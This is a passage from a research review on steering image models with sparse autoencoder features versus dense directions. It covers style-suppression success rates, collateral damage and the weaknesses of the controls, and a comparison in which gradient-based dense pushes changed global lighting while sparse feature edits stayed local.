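The classifier also failed to recognise the style in about 3.5% and 1.2% of the untouched images, so changing another style's feature had essentially no effect. This control is weaker than it seems, because a mosaic feature may rarely exceed its threshold in a watercolour picture, in which case the program changes almost nothing. The result shows that the rule intervenes mainly where it should, but not that an equally large push along an unrelated direction would be harmless.

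Success rates for individual styles varied widely around the averages. In SANA-Sprint, suppression worked in all the mosaic images but in only 2.5% of the Neon Lines images. In Nitro-1-PixArt, it worked in 32.5% of the mosaic images and 90% of the Neon Lines images. Some images that the classifier no longer assigned to the target style still had visible brushwork or pieces of mosaic.

Other autoencoders suppressed the target style more but also did more damage. One for Nitro-1-PixArt reached 86.0% suppression, while recognition of the other styles fell to 50.8%. Changing the wrong feature also made the target style unrecognisable in 50.7% of the images, so much of that autoencoder's apparent success was general damage. The researchers chose the best autoencoder using the same images they report results on, so the main results are probably a little better than they would be on new images.

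### When a dense push changes the lighting

One recent comparison seems to contradict the finding that dense directions are about as local as single features. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used a vision encoder and a decoder instead of a text-to-image model. The encoder turns an existing image into activations for small patches, and the decoder turns those activations back into an image. To strengthen or weaken a feature of the whole image, they changed the activations of the patches that influenced it most, either along the gradient, which is a dense direction, or along a combination of sparse autoencoder features.

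The dense and sparse pushes had the same size and covered the same patches, but only the dense one quickly changed the lighting and general appearance of the whole picture. In Gu and colleagues' example, the sparse push gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. They judged the change in lighting by looking at examples and did not measure the change outside the patches. They did measure how the target feature responded when they re-encoded the edited image, across 128 features with five images each. The response to the dense push deteriorated once the push exceeded 1% of the total size of the patch activations, while the sparse push worked over a much wider range.

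The two studies mean different things by "dense". The dense direction in *D-Scope* is the difference between two sets of activations that the model really produced, so following it leads towards a plausible image. The other study uses a gradient, which points in the direction that increases the target feature fastest and may not correspond to any natural image. This could explain why the *D-Scope* direction stayed about as local as a sparse feature, while the gradient changed the lighting everywhere.

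Gu and colleagues also found a feature whose effect depended on where they changed it. One of the patch features that contributed to the bird feature was an "elsewhere" feature, which is active away from an object but still helps indicate that the object is present. Changing this feature where it was active altered the picture a great deal, but changing it only at the patches they had selected for the bird edit had little visible effect.
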